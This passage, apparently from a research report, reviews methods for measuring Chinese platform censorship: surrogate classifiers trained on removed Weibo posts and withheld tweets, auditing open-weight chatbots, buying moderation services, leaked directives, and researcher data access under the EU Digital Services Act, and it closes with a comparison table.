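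The labels for critical comments were less reliable. The program that assigned them found 89 per cent of the critical comments in a test set, but a third of the comments it labelled critical were not critical. This weakens the finding about criticism more than the finding about the number of comments.

This kind of observation can show how people respond to a sudden change in a platform's rules, but it can't measure what the platform removes before publication. The results also cover only well-known official accounts, whose comment sections may differ from those of ordinary users.

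### Imitating the censor

Researchers can use observed removals to train a surrogate model, a classifier that imitates a censor's decisions. They can then test any number of posts on the model without publishing them.

Ze and colleagues tried this in 2025 with 274,356 Weibo posts from 2012, of which Weibo had censored 9,755. They compared six models, four of which appear here:

| Model | Macro-F1 | AUC |
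|---|---|---|
| Uses only the most suspicious word in a post | 0.567 | 0.773 |
| Compares all the words with an imaginary post certain to be censored | 0.744 | 0.806 |
| Neural network trained only on these posts | 0.754 | 0.893 |
| BERT, a language model trained on general Chinese text and then on these posts | 0.733 | 0.941 |

AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen censored post a higher score than a randomly chosen uncensored one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

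F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for censored posts and the F1 for uncensored posts. A program that labelled every post uncensored would score about 0.49, because its F1 would be nearly 1 for uncensored posts and 0 for censored posts. The best score of 0.754 implies an F1 of only about 0.5 for censored posts, which is what a model would get if it found half of them and was wrong about half the posts it flagged.

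The sample also made the task look easier than it is. Censored posts made up 3.6 per cent of it, but in Weiboscope's full data for 2012 only about 0.04 per cent of posts are marked "permission denied". A random sample of this size should have contained about 100 such posts, and it is unclear why this one contained nearly a hundred times as many. If BERT's scores for censored and uncensored posts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of uncensored posts would catch about 45 per cent of censored ones. Its precision would be 63 per cent in the sample but under 2 per cent on Weibo as a whole.

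Surrogates can do much better when the records are clearer. *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (Yadav, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used English-language tweets that Twitter had withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia between 2011 and 2020. Its best model reached an F1 of about 93 out of 100, weighted by category size. GPT-4o, which the study did not train on withheld tweets, had an accuracy of about 53 per cent. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that general knowledge is a poor substitute for examples of what a censor removed.

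Twitter recorded the countries in which it withheld a tweet, but when a Chinese filter blocks a post before publication, outsiders have no example to learn from. Surrogate models therefore reflect the selection bias in their training posts. Ze and colleagues trained their models on posts that had been public before Weibo removed them, and people rather than software did much of the removal that year.

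A surrogate can also predict a platform's deletions accurately without learning the rule behind them. Suppose a platform deletes everything that 50 activists write, whatever the subject, and the activists often mention farmland. A surrogate trained only on the text will learn to associate "farmland" with deletion. It will correctly predict most of the activists' deletions, but it will also flag a botanist's post about farmland soil, which the platform would leave alone.

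Ze and colleagues list words that appeared only in censored posts, including "Hongkong Revolution" but also "reputation", "shame" and "moron". Weibo is unlikely to have banned "reputation", which probably appeared in a few posts that censors deleted for another reason. Ze and colleagues also suspect that the time and place of posting, and checks for bots, affected Weibo's decisions, but their models had none of this information.

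Attempts to explain a surrogate have the same problem. Yadav and colleagues calculated Shapley values, which divide a model's score among the words in a post. These values can show which words the surrogate relied on, but not which ones led a government to request the removal. The researchers also had language models write reasons for the removals and asked people to judge them. People can judge whether a reason is plausible, but they can't tell whether it is true without seeing the government's order.

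For tweets, the account may matter as much as the text. *State & Geopolitical Censorship on Twitter (X)* (2025) tried to predict which accounts Twitter would withhold, and found that the content of their tweets was the most useful predictor. A model can therefore appear to have learned which statements are forbidden when it has instead learned the style of withheld accounts.

A small posting experiment can separate the two explanations. If the surrogate flags the word "farmland", a researcher can submit matched posts about soil, with and without the word, from accounts with no history of activism. Using the surrogate to choose which words to test reduces the number of posts needed, and the experiment shows whether the platform reacts to those words.

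### Open weights, leaks and legal access

Researchers would have to guess far less if they could examine the system itself. Some Chinese companies publish their chatbots' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run a copy. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex interviewed Jennifer Pan, who pointed out that people can also alter such models to remove some of their political constraints.

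An auditor with a copy of the model's weights needs no account, and the company can't recognise her or change her copy. If each answer takes ten seconds, one computer can answer 47,000 questions in under six days. But she can only study refusals that come from training, not the filters that the company runs around the model. No Chinese platform appears to have published the model that screens its users' posts.

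A researcher could perhaps come closer by buying moderation services from Baidu or Tencent, much as King and colleagues became customers of a forum software company. She could then submit texts and record the decisions without publishing anything. She would learn how the product behaves at her chosen settings, which may differ from those on Baidu's or Tencent's own platforms. She might also need a registered Chinese business, and her name would be on the account.

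Closed interfaces also limit what outsiders can collect. WeChat has no public API for collecting users' posts, and most Chinese social media apps require a real name. Someone abroad who collects public pages takes little legal risk. The risk is greater for anyone in China who lends an account, and probably greatest for an employee who copies internal files.

Automation may change which files leak. In Truex's interview, Margaret Roberts says that a government that relies on machines for surveillance depends less on people whose incentives differ from its own. A reviewer who smuggles out directives is an extreme example, and a company with fewer reviewers will have fewer of them. But automated systems produce written instructions and large datasets that can also leak. The files sorting articles into 38 categories became public because somebody left a server unsecured.

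The law can also require companies to share data. The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines that about a tenth of the EU's population uses each month. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that these companies must commission independent audits and give researchers access to data, and that the European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The services covered include TikTok and three Chinese shopping services, and the Commission added ChatGPT in August 2026.

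In practice, access has been slow. Researchers have been able to request internal data, such as details of how a platform's recommendations work, since 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025). One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October, the day the application website opened. The team reports in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) that the Irish regulator, which is responsible for TikTok, rejected the application on 19 February 2026 for failing five of seven criteria. The regulator wanted more proof that the applicants were researchers, were independent of commercial interests and could keep the data secure. Two of the applicants had taken part in a pilot of the system. Officials were still meeting platforms in May 2026 to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted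 researchers* (2026).

Companies have also resisted sharing public data. The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025, partly over researchers' access to public data. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to comply, and Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that X has six months to carry it out.

The law covers research on "systemic risks in the EU", according to the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025). A researcher could try to use it to learn why TikTok removed a German user's video about Xinjiang, but not why Douyin removed a similar one in Shanghai. The data would also come from the company and may contain errors. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention a Meta programme that gave academics data containing inconsistencies.

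A platform's internal records could reveal how many posts its filters stopped before publication, which outside observers cannot determine. The LeTV directives show that Chinese regulators already ask for this figure, but the completed reports are not public.

The table compares what each method can still establish. Unless a row mentions chatbots or the EU, it refers to posts on Chinese platforms.

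| Method | What was removed | By whom or what | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving published posts and checking them later | Posts deleted after publication, except those that disappear between checks | Sometimes clear from notices or error messages | Which subjects and users lose more posts, if filters have not distorted the sample |
| Submitting test posts | Large differences between chosen kinds of post, including blocks before publication | The platform, but often not whether software or a person decided | Which feature of a post caused its removal, but not whose aim this served |
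| Searching for trigger words | Exact words or combinations, if the filter uses a list | Software | Little, because the list may come from an order or from a company's guess |
| Questioning a chatbot repeatedly | Refusals and blocked answers on a given date | Often clear whether the model or a filter was responsible | Comparison with foreign models suggests a political cause |
| Running a model with open weights | Refusals that come from training, in samples of any size | The developer's training | Not whether the state asked for a particular refusal |
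| Training a surrogate model | Predictions about posts like those already seen to disappear | Nothing | Ideas to test by submitting posts |
| Reading leaked directives and files | What officials or managers wanted removed, but seldom what was | The office or company that gave the order | The best evidence of stated aims, though only for orders that leaked |
| Legally required access in the EU | Potentially all removals on the EU services of large platforms | The company's own records | The company's stated reason |
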